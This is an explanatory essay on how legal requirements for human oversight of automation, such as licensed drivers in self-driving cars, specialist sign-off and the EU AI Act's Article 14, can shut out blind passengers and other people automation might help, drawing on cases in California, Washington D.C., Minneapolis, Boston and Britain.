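# When required human oversight shuts out the people automation would help most

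## How an oversight requirement can shut people out

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person watches the system, checks its output or stands ready to take over. Legislators tend to require it where a mistake could injure people or deprive them of a right, as in driving, medicine or policing. Most of the debate about these laws is over whether the overseer helps. But requiring an overseer can also leave some people without the service, sometimes the people who would gain most from automation.

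Stanley (2025), in *I am blind. Self-driving cars like Waymo give people like me independence*, wrote that drivers in Washington, D.C., refuse blind passengers with guide dogs weekly, if not daily, although federal law forbids it. On a trip to the West Coast, she rode in a Waymo, a taxi with nobody at the wheel, and for once did not feel like a special case. Stanley, who directs advocacy at the American Council of the Blind, wants D.C. officials to let Waymo remove the human from behind the wheel there too.

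Suppose a patient with diabetes lives four hours from the nearest eye specialist. Her local clinic has a camera that photographs the retina and software that grades the picture in minutes. If the law requires a specialist to confirm the grade, and no specialist has time, she goes home without a result.

### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

An oversight mandate is a legal rule that allows an automated system to act only with a person supervising, approving or ready to take over. In Washington, D.C., companies may only test self-driving vehicles, and every test needs an operator behind the wheel who is ready to take over, according to *Autonomous Vehicles (AVs) in the District*, a page from the city's transport department (DDOT). A bill to allow driverless taxis failed in a council committee on 12 November 2026, as Bash (2026) reported in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC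 fails*.

Forms of oversight differ greatly in how much human time they require. A person may have to approve each decision before it takes effect, which engineers call having a human in the loop. When the approver is a licensed professional, such as the eye specialist above, the approval is called a sign-off. Alternatively, the system may act by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. For example, a safety monitor sits in a self-driving vehicle and can take over the controls, but does not approve the thousands of small decisions the car makes each hour. A person can also review results in aggregate rather than individual decisions, by tracking error rates or checking a sample of last month's cases.

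Aggregate monitoring and review of individual outputs can happen at the same time. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical setting in which one person watches the system's technical functions in aggregate while clinicians judge individual outputs.

The difference matters for exclusion because signing off on every case takes more staff time than checking a sample. Suppose a screening programme reads 10,000 images a year. If a professional must sign off on each one, the programme needs 10,000 reviews a year, and every patient waits for one. Checking 200 images a month takes only 2,400 reviews a year and keeps no patient waiting, but the reviewer finds an error only after it has reached the patient.

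### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets the human oversight requirements for "high-risk" systems. This legal category includes certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and AI that serves a safety function in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the current text. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider may build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

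The article then lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to spot anomalies. They must stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, and to disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar.

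Nearly all of Article 14's requirements concern people's ability to intervene. It forbids the deployer to act before people have confirmed the result only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance from their faces), where two competent people must each check separately. That duty doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. So a hospital could probably satisfy Article 14 for many systems without having a doctor sign off on every output, though another law might still require it.

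Article 14 also does not require private users to oversee their own tools. It concerns oversight by deployers, and the Act's definition of "deployer", included in the annotated text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, leaves out anyone using AI in a personal, non-professional activity. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a practitioners' guide. If Article 14 does end up excluding anyone, a shortage of such people is the most likely reason.

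The EU AI Act's human oversight requirement excludes nobody yet because it does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Legislators said they moved the dates because technical standards and national authorities were running late. Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Act mostly does not apply directly to motor vehicles, whose own sector laws are to adopt matching requirements later.

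### The jobs a human overseer does

To judge whether a system could do without human oversight, we need to know what the oversight is for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives practical reasons (a person can detect wrong or discriminatory outputs and can act as a fallback when the system fails) and an ethical one, accountability. It helps to consider these reasons separately, and to add two more that definitions of oversight tend to leave out.

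Catching errors takes expertise, such as knowing what a diseased retina looks like. Stopping the system takes control and often speed, but may take very little expertise. An attendant who knows nothing about software can press a red button when a car drives towards a crowd. Bearing responsibility takes someone who can be held accountable. A doctor who signs a prescription after barely glancing at it still gives the patient someone to complain about and the licensing board someone to discipline.

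Only the affected person, or someone entitled to speak for them, can give consent. A cardiologist can confirm that an operation is advisable but cannot agree to it on the patient's behalf. People also provide practical help that has little to do with supervising a machine. Taxi drivers, for example, lift luggage, fold wheelchairs and tell blind passengers which door is the right one. If a taxi has no driver because the car no longer needs one, passengers lose that help.

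A single person often does several of these jobs at once, so people who disagree about removing the human can easily be talking about different jobs. Those who propose removal usually offer a substitute assurance, a safeguard in place of the required human, such as a tested error limit, an audit or developer liability. Each covers only some of the jobs. Liability insurance pays for an injury but does not prevent it. Remote assistance, in which staff outside a vehicle advise it or its passengers when a problem arises, may get a stuck car moving but cannot fold a wheelchair. The human may also not have been doing the job well in the first place. Ditz and colleagues count doubts about whether people can effectively oversee AI among the most prominent criticisms of human oversight.

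Lawmakers may also require human oversight for reasons other than serving the user. Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, judged that the proposal was motivated more by the wish to protect drivers' jobs than by safety. Offering another way to assure safety, however good its record, does not address the concern about jobs.

### Three routes to exclusion

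The most direct way to shut someone out is to require the user to qualify as the overseer. Washington, D.C.'s 2013 law on autonomous vehicles, since repealed, did this. The D.C. Council's *Code of the District of Columbia* allowed such a vehicle on public roads only with a driver in the control seat, prepared to take over at any moment, and defined a driver as a person with a valid licence. A blind person could ride only with someone who could have driven them anyway. The National Federation of the Blind's *From the Backseat to the Driver's Seat* describes the same assumption, that someone capable of manual control had to be present at all times, as widely held in the early days of the technology.

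The user and the overseer can be different people. In an example from Ditz and colleagues, a patient who needs no qualifications talks to a mental-health chatbot while oversight staff watch the exchange for signs of danger. The testing law that the D.C. Council later adopted similarly refers to a "test operator" who is physically present, and that wording does not require the passenger to be the operator. Under the present rules, Stanley therefore has no driverless taxi to hail because the city permits only testing, not because she cannot drive.

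The second way a mandate excludes people, and probably the most common in medicine, is through a shortage of professionals. The law requires a licensed professional, but the nearest one is far away, fully booked or too expensive. Rural and poor patients are the ones who go without, although the law never mentions them. How many go without depends on the kind of oversight. If a professional must sign off on each case, the service can reach only as many people as professionals have time for, whereas one specialist reviewing results in aggregate could cover a whole region.

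Finally, the approval step may be unusable. An AI agent, which carries out tasks such as filling in forms or buying goods, may stop and ask its user to confirm the next action. If a blind user's screen reader does not announce the request, or the request expires before someone with a tremor can reach the button, the task ends. These users are competent and willing to decide, and may well have turned to the agent because they could not use the original form.

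Some of this exclusion follows from what effective oversight requires. Ditz and colleagues and Faas and colleagues both rely on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, who hold that an effective overseer needs four things: enough knowledge to recognise trouble, the power to change what the system does, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job well. A blind passenger alone in a car with an ordinary steering wheel is motivated but lacks the means to oversee it. A patient looking at a photograph of her own retina lacks the knowledge to recognise a problem. A rule that accepted anyone as overseer would exclude fewer people but would probably protect them less.

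Removing the human is also only one of several remedies. If the user cannot qualify as the overseer, the law can let the operating company supply one. If specialists are scarce, sign-off by video link or more training places may help. If the approval step is broken, a better interface can fix it. Stanley's letter describes drivers breaking an existing law, which the city could enforce. She would presumably answer that blind people have been waiting a long time for that. To show that a mandate excludes people, one needs evidence that they would have used the service and that the mandate, not price or location, kept it from them. One also needs evidence of their realistic alternative, meaning what they would get if the automated service were unavailable, which may be nothing.

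### A break-even example

In this invented example, 1,000 people need a service. If a professional must sign off on each case, there are only enough professionals to serve 400 people, and 1% of those served suffer a serious error. Without sign-off, 900 people are served and 2% of them suffer a serious error. Each service counts as 1, each serious error as a loss of *h*, and going unserved as 0, so *h* is the number of services one would give up to prevent one error.

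| Rule | People served | Serious errors | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-off required | 400 | 4 | 400 − 4*h* |
| No sign-off | 900 | 18 | 900 − 18*h* |

The two rules give the same total when 400 − 4*h* = 900 − 18*h*, or 14*h* = 500, which puts *h* at about 36. Requiring sign-off gives a higher total than removing it when *h* is above that figure, and a lower one when *h* is below it. At *h* = 20, the totals are 320 with sign-off and 540 without. At *h* = 50, they are 200 with sign-off and 0 without.

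The break-even *h* depends heavily on the inputs. If the unsupervised error rate were 1.5% instead of 2%, the break-even *h* would rise to about 53. If the health service hired enough professionals to sign off 700 cases, the break-even *h* would fall to about 18, because removing the oversight requirement would then add only 200 people.

Of the 900, the 500 newcomers get 500 services and 10 serious errors, so as a group they gain if *h* is below 50. The 400 who would have been served anyway get nothing new and suffer 4 more errors. When *h* is between 36 and 50, removing the mandate therefore helps the people it shut out but lowers the total. A mixed rule, which keeps sign-off for the 400 and lets the other 500 use the system alone, is worth 900 − 14*h*. That beats full removal at every *h* and compulsory sign-off whenever *h* is below 50. The objections are that it gives the riskier version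 to the people with the least choice, and that clinics may stop paying for sign-off once they can lawfully skip it.

A single *h* is also too crude, because the same error rate can be tolerable in a screening test but not in a treatment. If software misses an eye disease in someone who would otherwise have had no test, she is about as well off as she would have been without it, unless the false all-clear keeps her from seeking care later. But if software prescribes the wrong drug, it causes harm that the patient would not otherwise have suffered.

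The sum also leaves out everyone outside the 1,000. A pedestrian, for example, shares the risk from a driverless taxi but gets no ride. If removal also caused five serious injuries to bystanders, each counted at *h*, the tie would drop from 36 to about 26. If the automated car were safer for pedestrians than the supervised one, the tie would rise instead. The total also doesn't show how the errors are distributed among users. If all 18 fell on 100 people whom the system handles badly, those people would face an 18% chance of serious harm, even though the average is 2%.

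The sum also depends on the excluded people wanting what removal would give them. Stanley wants it, but others may not. Giles (2026) reported in *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* that disabled campaigners in London, where the authorities have approved trials of driverless taxis, were concerned about the technology's safety and accessibility and saw it as a diversion from making public transport accessible. If 200 of the 500 newcomers felt the same way and stayed away, removal would serve 700 people with 14 serious errors, and the tie would fall to 30.

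## California's licensed-driver rule and blind passengers

In 2012 Google released a short film of Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, running errands in one of its self-driving cars. Mahan sat in the driver's seat while the car drove. The film showed who might want such a car, but it proved little about safety because Google had carefully planned the route and someone rode with Mahan.

California passed its first law on these vehicles the same year and left the detailed rules to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driving licences. The DMV's first testing rules, in 2014, required a person in the driver's seat. The first wave of state laws generally presumed a human behind the wheel, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *California Prepares Driverless Testing Regulations for the Next Wave of AVs*, and a handful of states copied California's laws almost word for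 word. California's decisions could therefore affect blind people in other states.

### A licensed driver, just in case

In December 2015 the DMV published draft rules for public use of driverless cars. The rules would require every car to have a steering wheel and a licensed driver in case something went wrong, Bloomberg reported in January 2016. Google objected that they would limit the technology's potential. Bryan Bashin, who ran the LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired in San Francisco and used a white cane, thought a driverless car would be among the biggest advances for blind people since Braille. He expected it to spare him the hassles of public transport, his realistic alternative, and let him reach suburban destinations he couldn't easily get to.

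The draft excluded blind people without singling them out. Someone travelling alone would have to be the car's driver, which requires a licence, and blind people cannot meet the eyesight standard for one. This held even if the car never needed anyone to steer. A blind person could therefore ride only with a licensed companion, as under Washington's 2013 law.

A licence requirement is useful for some automated cars but not others. SAE International, an engineering body, sorts automated driving into levels. A Level 3 car drives itself but may need a human to take over, so a blind person alone in one would be in danger. A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop without help, though it works only in certain places and conditions, and a Level 5 car would work anywhere. In a Level 4 taxi, the passenger's licence certifies a skill she will never use. California's regulators thought the cars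 were not yet good enough to go without a driver. That worry was reasonable in 2015, but testing the cars would address it better than licensing the passengers.

The draft never took effect, so it did not deny anyone a ride. Evidence that blind people wanted these cars came later, from surveys. *Fully Autonomous Vehicles for People with Visual Impairment* (Fink, Holz and Giudice, 2021) describes a 2020 study by Brinkley and colleagues, who surveyed 516 people and held focus groups with 38 blind and low-vision participants. Nearly nine in ten survey respondents viewed fully autonomous vehicles positively, more than 90% were interested in owning one, and 94.3% were concerned about laws that would stop people with visual impairments from operating them. Very few respondents could have tried such a car, so these figures are probably a better measure of hope than of future use. Bennett and colleagues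 surveyed 211 blind and visually impaired people in the UK and found similar hope, along with doubts that designers would meet blind people's needs and concerns about safety, cost, and getting in and out of the vehicles.

### What the 2018 rules demanded instead

The DMV eventually stopped requiring a licensed driver in the car. Its amended rules took effect on 1 April 2018, according to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. They created a permit for testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat and made a second permit available for "deployment", meaning use by the public outside a test programme. The conditions below come from the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a later edition of the same rules.

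| Condition | Driverless testing (section 227.38 and related sections) | Driverless deployment (section 228.06 and related sections) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permit | A driverless testing permit; the company may not charge fares | A deployment permit, following testing |
| Communication link | Two-way link between passengers and a remote operator; the company continuously monitors the link and the vehicle | Two-way link between any passengers and "the remote operator, if any" |
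| Remote operator | Training, and a licence for the type of vehicle | No separate training clause |
| Safe stopping | A Level 4 or 5 system | A description of how the car will stop completely after a dangerous failure, away from traffic lanes where practicable |
| Police and fire crews | A plan telling them how to deal with the car, reviewed at least yearly | The same plan |
| Evidence of safety | Earlier tests in controlled conditions resembling the intended roads | The company's certification that the cars are safe, with a summary of test miles, methods and collisions |
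| Crash data | A report on each collision within ten days | A recorder that keeps sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision |
| Federal standards | Compliance or an exemption | Compliance or an exemption, including for cars without a steering wheel |
| Paying for injuries | Insurance, a bond or self-insurance for $5 million | Insurance, a bond or self-insurance |
| Local government | Written notice of the roads, times and number of vehicles | No notice required by section 228.06 |

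Several of these conditions cover jobs the driver in the car used to do, but none replaces the driver's practical help. The car must stop itself because nobody is there to take the wheel. The link lets passengers call on a remote operator if the technology fails or another emergency arises, as the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) explained. The plan for police and fire crews covers what a driver would have told them at the roadside: where to find the registration and proof of insurance, how to tell whether the car is still driving itself, and how to turn off self-driving and move the car.

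The assurance that the cars were safe came largely from the companies themselves. A manufacturer had to certify that it had tested its cars and was satisfied they were safe, and had to show the DMV a summary of the testing. But section 228.06 set no maximum crash rate. Crash records large enough to test the companies' confidence came only after driverless taxis were carrying the public.

The rules' definition of a passenger mattered as much to blind travellers as any safety condition. A passenger is an occupant with "no role in the operation of that vehicle" while it drives itself. Passengers may summon the car and enter a destination, but they do not monitor or drive it. So a person could now ride alone without being the driver, and needed no licence. To take paying passengers, a company must first get the DMV's permits and then one from the state's Public Utilities Commission, according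 to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an analysis of a more recent bill.

During testing, the required supervisor could work remotely. The rules defined an autonomous test vehicle as one that needs a test driver or remote operator to "continuously supervise" its driving, and both had to hold a licence. But for deployment, the DMV defined an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive without anyone controlling or monitoring it. Together with the words "if any" in the table, this suggests that a company could run a public service with nobody supervising the driving. The company still needed a remote operator to be available whenever the car was operating, and its police and fire plan had to tell crews how to reach that operator.

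### How many states still require a licence

Other states took longer to distinguish passengers from drivers. Fink and colleagues found that, as of January 2021, ten states and the District of Columbia required a driving licence in all situations, even for a fully autonomous vehicle. The states were Arkansas, Connecticut, Illinois, Iowa, Michigan, New Hampshire, New York, Ohio, Utah and Vermont, though Arkansas's requirement was due to start that August. Seven more states required a licence only at some levels of automation, which makes sense if a Level 3 car may hand control back to a person.

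Not all of the 11 places required a licensed person inside the car. Fink and colleagues point out that some of the laws, such as Michigan's, let the licensed operator monitor the vehicle from elsewhere and take control remotely. The licence requirement in such a law would not stop a blind person from riding alone.

It has probably fallen further since. Washington, D.C., has repealed its 2013 law, so at most ten of the 11 requirements remain in their 2021 form. A new count would have to record where the licensed person must sit, because that matters more to a blind passenger than whether the law mentions a licence.

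Fink and colleagues argue that no fully autonomous vehicle should require a driving licence, because such vehicles are likely to have no steering wheel or pedals. Their conclusion seems right for Level 4 and 5 cars, but their reason is weaker than it needs to be, because a taxi can have a steering wheel that passengers never have to use. They also support a separate operator's licence with an age requirement but no driving or vision test, an idea from Brinkley and colleagues' research. That could help a blind person who wants to own a car in a state that requires some kind of licence, but it would only add paperwork for a taxi passenger in California.

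### The federal remedy

Blind advocates want Congress to set one rule for every state. In its *Letter to Senate Commerce, Science, and Technology Committee leaders* (2026), sent on 2 February, the National Federation of the Blind asked senators to include a national framework for autonomous vehicles in a larger transport bill and to prohibit requiring a driving licence to hail or use a fully autonomous vehicle. It cited the AV Accessibility Act, H.R. 4419, as a model. That bill was then before the House, with no sign that it would soon pass on its own.

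*Autonomous Vehicle Accessibility Act*, a fact sheet from Rep. Stanton's office that seems to date from an earlier introduction of the bill in January 2024, describes two main provisions. The bill would bar states from issuing driving licences in a way that prevents a disabled person from riding as a passenger in a Level 4 or 5 vehicle. It would also require the Secretary of Transportation to study how to make pickup and drop-off points easier for disabled people to find and use. The National Federation of the Blind, the Blinded Veterans Association and Waymo supported the bill.

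As described there, the Act would help a blind person in a state that treats her as the driver. It probably would not help where a city requires the company to put its own employee behind the wheel, because the passenger needs no licence there. Washington has this requirement for testing, and the proposal in Minneapolis would impose it too. The Federation's letter refers to a licence "for any human operator", which might apply more broadly, but much would depend on the final wording.

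In 2017 the House unanimously passed the first SELF DRIVE Act, a national framework for these vehicles, but it stalled in the Senate. According to Fink and colleagues, a 2020 version would have barred states from licensing the use of highly automated vehicles in a way that discriminates against disabled people. Members introduced another version, H.R. 7390, in February 2026, with an explicit statement that federal law would override state and local laws on autonomous vehicles. In April the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered it speculative whether Congress would ever enact the bill.

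A broad override might remove licence requirements that exclude blind passengers, but it might also remove conditions like those California imposed when it allowed cars to operate without a driver, such as the plan for police and fire crews. The narrower ban in the AV Accessibility Act avoids this trade-off.

### Britain's "user-in-charge"

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 handles the problem by distinguishing between journeys that need a "user-in-charge" and journeys that don't. A user-in-charge is someone who sits where they could take the controls while the car drives itself. They must be fit and licensed to drive, because the car may signal them to take over, but the Act generally protects them from prosecution for how the car drives itself. If the authorities have approved the car for journeys without a user-in-charge, everyone aboard is a passenger, and a licensed company is responsible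 for overseeing the trip.

A blind person cannot be a user-in-charge but can travel alone where the car doesn't need one. The seven American states that tied their licence requirement to the level of automation made much the same distinction, but British law is clearer about who takes on the responsibility. The Act also requires the authorities, when they decide whether to permit an automated passenger service, to consider whether it would improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled passengers, which is a much weaker duty than requiring every taxi to be accessible. Most of this depends on further regulations, and in 2025 the government aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

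### A licence for the remote driver

In California, the argument has shifted to remote staff. The California DMV says the new rules it adopted in 2026 took effect on 28 April. The 2026 edition of its *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes two jobs that the old term "remote operator" did not clearly separate. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot handle, and may set it a new goal, but does not drive it. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. Remote drivers need a valid driving licence, training and a DMV permit. The DMV applies its requirements for remote staff to both test and deployed vehicles.

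A bill by state senator Dave Cortese, SB 1246, would have gone further. As it stood in March 2026, it would have required both remote drivers and remote assistants to be in the United States and hold a California licence. Passenger services would have needed at least one of these workers for every three vehicles at all times. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that Waymo was using remote staff in the Philippines and in other American states, though the company had told Congress that these staff did not directly steer or drive its cars.

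Cortese based his case largely on a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco. The power cut stalled about 1,500 Waymo vehicles, and emergency crews who called for help reportedly waited up to 53 minutes, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. The bill's sponsor, the union SEIU California, reported more than 1,500 stoppages, which could include repeat stops by the same car. Either way, Waymo had too few people to handle so many cars at once.

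The staffing ratio would have shortened waits when many cars stopped at once. Suppose all 1,500 cars in a fleet stop together and each needs five minutes of one person's attention. With one worker for every three cars, 500 people clear the queue in 15 minutes. With one for every 30, which is closer to the "dozens of vehicles" per worker that Cortese described, 50 people need two and a half hours. But the three-car ratio would require the company to employ ten times as many people on ordinary days too. If it raised fares or ran fewer cars as a result, some passengers would again go without rides because of a shortage of overseers. The United Spinal Association, a disability organisation, joined the industry coalition that opposed the bill. The coalition argued that inflexible requirements would limit the technology's benefits, including those for mobility.

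The legislature passed a much narrower bill, by 65 votes to 11 in the Assembly and 28 to 7 in the Senate, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), drops the staffing ratio and requires only remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. Legislators justified the location requirement by the risk of longer communication delays. The narrower requirement fits that reason better, because delay matters much more when someone is steering a car remotely than when someone is advising it to take another street. The Act also mentions protecting transport workers, so safety wasn't the only motive.

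Companies must have enough staff to respond immediately to every request for support, rather than meet a set ratio, with an exception for wider failures of the phone network. A large power cut could trigger that exception just when many cars need help at once. Companies must also send a technician to the scene when emergency officials ask for one. They can be fined up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes after such a request, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). These rules all take effect in July 2028.

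California no longer requires a person to watch each turn of a deployed taxi, ready to grab the wheel. It still requires human help with breakdowns and emergencies, but that help now comes from outside the car, and the state has since tightened the rules for it. A separate law already requires companies to monitor the status of every driverless vehicle on public roads and answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, with a remote operator who can immobilise the vehicle or get it moved. The driving licence requirement now applies to any employee who drives the car remotely, rather than to a person inside it. A blind passenger can therefore ride alone, but she still depends on the company having enough people on duty when the car gets stuck.

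## Minneapolis's vote to require a person in every driverless taxi

In 2026, members of the Minneapolis City Council tried to keep a person in every driverless taxi, while California was writing rules for staff outside the car. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had been testing in the Minneapolis area since November 2025 with fewer than ten cars, all with drivers in the front seat (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). The company planned to eventually carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel.

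### The ordinance and the veto

The ordinance would have required a safety monitor in every driverless taxi whenever it was operating. The monitor would have needed a driving licence and "immediate access to controls for steering, braking, and acceleration". Companies would have had to pay monitors at least the minimum wage and get a city licence to operate, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). The rules were to start in October 2027.

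A council committee backed the ordinance by seven votes to four on 29 September, with two members absent, and the full council passed it on 1 October with seven of its 13 members in favour. By the next day, Mayor Jacob Frey had vetoed it and was explaining his decision on television (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). His spokesperson had already called the ordinance "a back door ban" and said it would tempt the state to override the city (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday*). Frey wanted the state to write the rules.

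The council got seven of the nine votes it needed to overturn the veto on 15 October, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* reports that five members voted against. Supporters said they would try again.

Blind people in Minneapolis are still waiting for a driverless taxi service after the veto, because of unsettled state law rather than the ordinance. Minnesota has no law written for these vehicles. Some council members think this leaves companies free to operate, but state senator Scott Dibble disagrees because the state's driving laws are written for cars with drivers. In 2025 a state task force recommended allowing driverless cars under new regulations, but legislators failed to agree on any in 2026. It is also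 unclear whether a city has the power to regulate the cars at all.

### Jobs, safety and time to study

Supporters talked most about jobs. Council member Robin Wonsley, who co-wrote the ordinance, said that automation has a record of displacing workers. Her colleague Jamal Osman said that drivers spend their earnings in the city, while money spent on Waymo rides goes to Silicon Valley. Immigrants make up more than half of Minnesota's rideshare drivers, according to MPR News' *St. Paul council members join Minneapolis in push for regulating driverless rideshare* (2026). Osman, whose ward has a large East African community, had warned in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Some Minneapolis City Council members want to stop Waymo driverless cars* (2025) that the technology would put thousands of people out of work.

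The size of the loss is hard to predict. Hwa Jeong Kim, a council member in neighbouring St. Paul, cited an estimate that rideshare drivers generate $561 million in economic output in Minnesota and $43 million in state and local taxes. Those figures cover the whole trade, which driverless taxis would not replace all at once. Goldman Sachs projected that driverless taxis would have about 8% of the American rideshare market by 2030. If they took the same share in Minnesota and output fell in proportion, the loss would be about $45 million a year, before counting anything the new companies spent locally. Minneapolis would probably bear most of it, since Waymo is testing there.

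The ordinance could have protected drivers because companies might either hire them as monitors or stay out of Minneapolis. Most drivers would probably be better off if the companies stayed out. Minnesota recently adopted minimum pay standards for rideshare drivers, according to MinneapoliMedia's *Minneapolis Moves to Regulate Driverless Vehicles Before Waymo Arrives* (2026), while the ordinance promised monitors only the ordinary minimum wage. Waymo called the proposal a "de facto ban", and the case for the ordinance as job protection is strongest if Waymo was right.

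On safety, Wonsley pointed to Waymo cars elsewhere that had caused traffic jams, got in the way of emergency crews and passed stopped school buses. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center poll, 71% of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car. Opponents of the ordinance answered that the cars crash less often than people do, and some residents told the council about Uber and Lyft drivers who broke traffic rules.

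Wonsley also argued that the October 2027 start gave the council time to adjust the rules as it learned more. That seems a good reason to study the cars, but a weaker reason to pass the requirement first. St. Paul's council commissioned a study from its planning commission and left open whether to require monitors. California used monitors during testing, then let companies apply to operate without them. BikeMN, a Minnesota cycling group, also wants a phased introduction. It asks in its *connected and autonomous vehicles policy position* that automated vehicles be the best drivers on the road, not just better than the average person, and that safety standards pay more attention to people outside the car.

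### Boston proposed it first

Boston councillors Henry Santana and Erin Murphy sponsored an ordinance similar to Minneapolis's, which went to committee on 6 August 2025, according to the City of Boston's *City Council Committee On Government Operations Hearing On Docket #1432*. Bloomberg Government's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025) reported that it would have required a human operator in the vehicle who could intervene. Rogelberg's September 2026 claim that no other American city had proposed or passed a similar measure is therefore wrong about proposals.

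The Boston proposal was stricter than Minneapolis's. It would have barred self-driving cars until the city had studied their effect on rideshare drivers' jobs and set permit requirements. After that, it would have allowed cars with an operator on board. It would also have created an advisory board that included trade unionists, according to the Teamsters (2025), a union which represents many transport workers. Santana said he wanted to protect jobs from a "robotaxi takeover", the magazine Reason (2025) reported. In late October 2025 the committee's chair said the text needed more work before a vote, according to Claims Journal (2025).

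Unions have made the same demand well beyond these two cities. By May 2026, groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had blocked bills favourable to the industry in at least eight states that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls*. A Teamsters spokesperson said the union would fight any bill it considered dangerous that lacked a human operator requirement and a right for local communities to set their own rules. At a Boston rally, the Teamsters (2025) called driverless cars and trucks a serious threat to both safety and jobs. Rideshare unions also say the cars cannot handle severe weather, road hazards or disrupted traffic.

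### What a monitor would cost per trip

The Minneapolis ordinance, unlike California's 2015 draft, required the company to supply the licensed person, so a blind passenger could have booked a monitored taxi like anyone else. If the ordinance excluded her, it did so by raising fares or by keeping the service from opening.

The minimum wage in Minneapolis will be $17.02 an hour from January 2027, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota and Minneapolis minimum wages going up*, so that rate would have applied in October. The added cost per trip depends on how many trips a car completes in an hour, counting time spent waiting and driving to pickups. The trip rates below are assumptions.

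| Trips per hour | Monitor's wage per trip |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | $17.02 |
| 2 | $8.51 |
| 3 | $5.67 |

Two trips an hour seems a reasonable middle case. Payroll taxes, breaks and training would push the cost per trip above $8.51. Monitoring a car around the clock would cost about $408 a day, or $149,000 a year, and the nightly cost would be the same whether demand was high or low.

A monitored Waymo would not necessarily cost $8.51 more than an Uber, because an Uber fare already pays for a driver. But Waymo would have to pay for a person as well as the sensors, computers and remote staff that were supposed to replace that person. It already pays people to sit in its test cars, and it could perhaps match Uber's price at a loss for a while. It is hard to see why it would build a large service that way when it can expand in cities without the requirement. Waymo has an interest in calling the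 rule a ban, but the arithmetic supports that description. Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis* reached the same conclusion about the Boston proposal.

A blind resident is therefore most likely to lose out because the service opens years late or never opens. Without it, she would realistically keep using what she uses now, which for many people is Uber or Lyft. How much the delay harms her then depends partly on how their drivers treat her.

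### Drivers who refuse guide dogs

Justin Salisbury, who is blind, told the Minneapolis council that drivers sometimes suddenly cancel his rides and that he wonders whether his disability is the reason. Other blind residents, especially those with service animals, had told him they struggle to get rides. He linked poor transport to disabled people's difficulty getting jobs. He endorsed the technology mildly, saying in MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026) that he "might" take an autonomous vehicle if given the choice.

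Stanley made her complaint about drivers who refuse guide dogs in a letter to the US Senate for the American Council of the Blind (2026). She added that blind people without dogs had told her about drivers who did not want to bother with a disabled passenger. She had taken about six trips in autonomous vehicles and had never worried about being refused. On her first, in Phoenix in April 2025, she travelled in a car entirely alone for the first time.

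The US Justice Department made the same complaint in September 2025, when it sued Uber, alleging that the company's drivers routinely refuse disabled people, including passengers with service animals or folding wheelchairs. Uber disputed the allegations and said it did not tolerate such refusals. MPR News, in its coverage of the Minneapolis vote, cited a settlement Lyft reached that guarantees rides for people with service animals.

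This evidence makes it very likely that refusals are common enough to matter, but it doesn't give a rate. People who have had bad experiences are more likely to testify, and a passenger whose driver cancels before arriving often cannot know why. A better test would be to send matched passengers with and without guide dogs on the same routes and count the refusals. Even a modest rate could be serious for someone travelling to work, because she has to plan for a possible refusal every morning.

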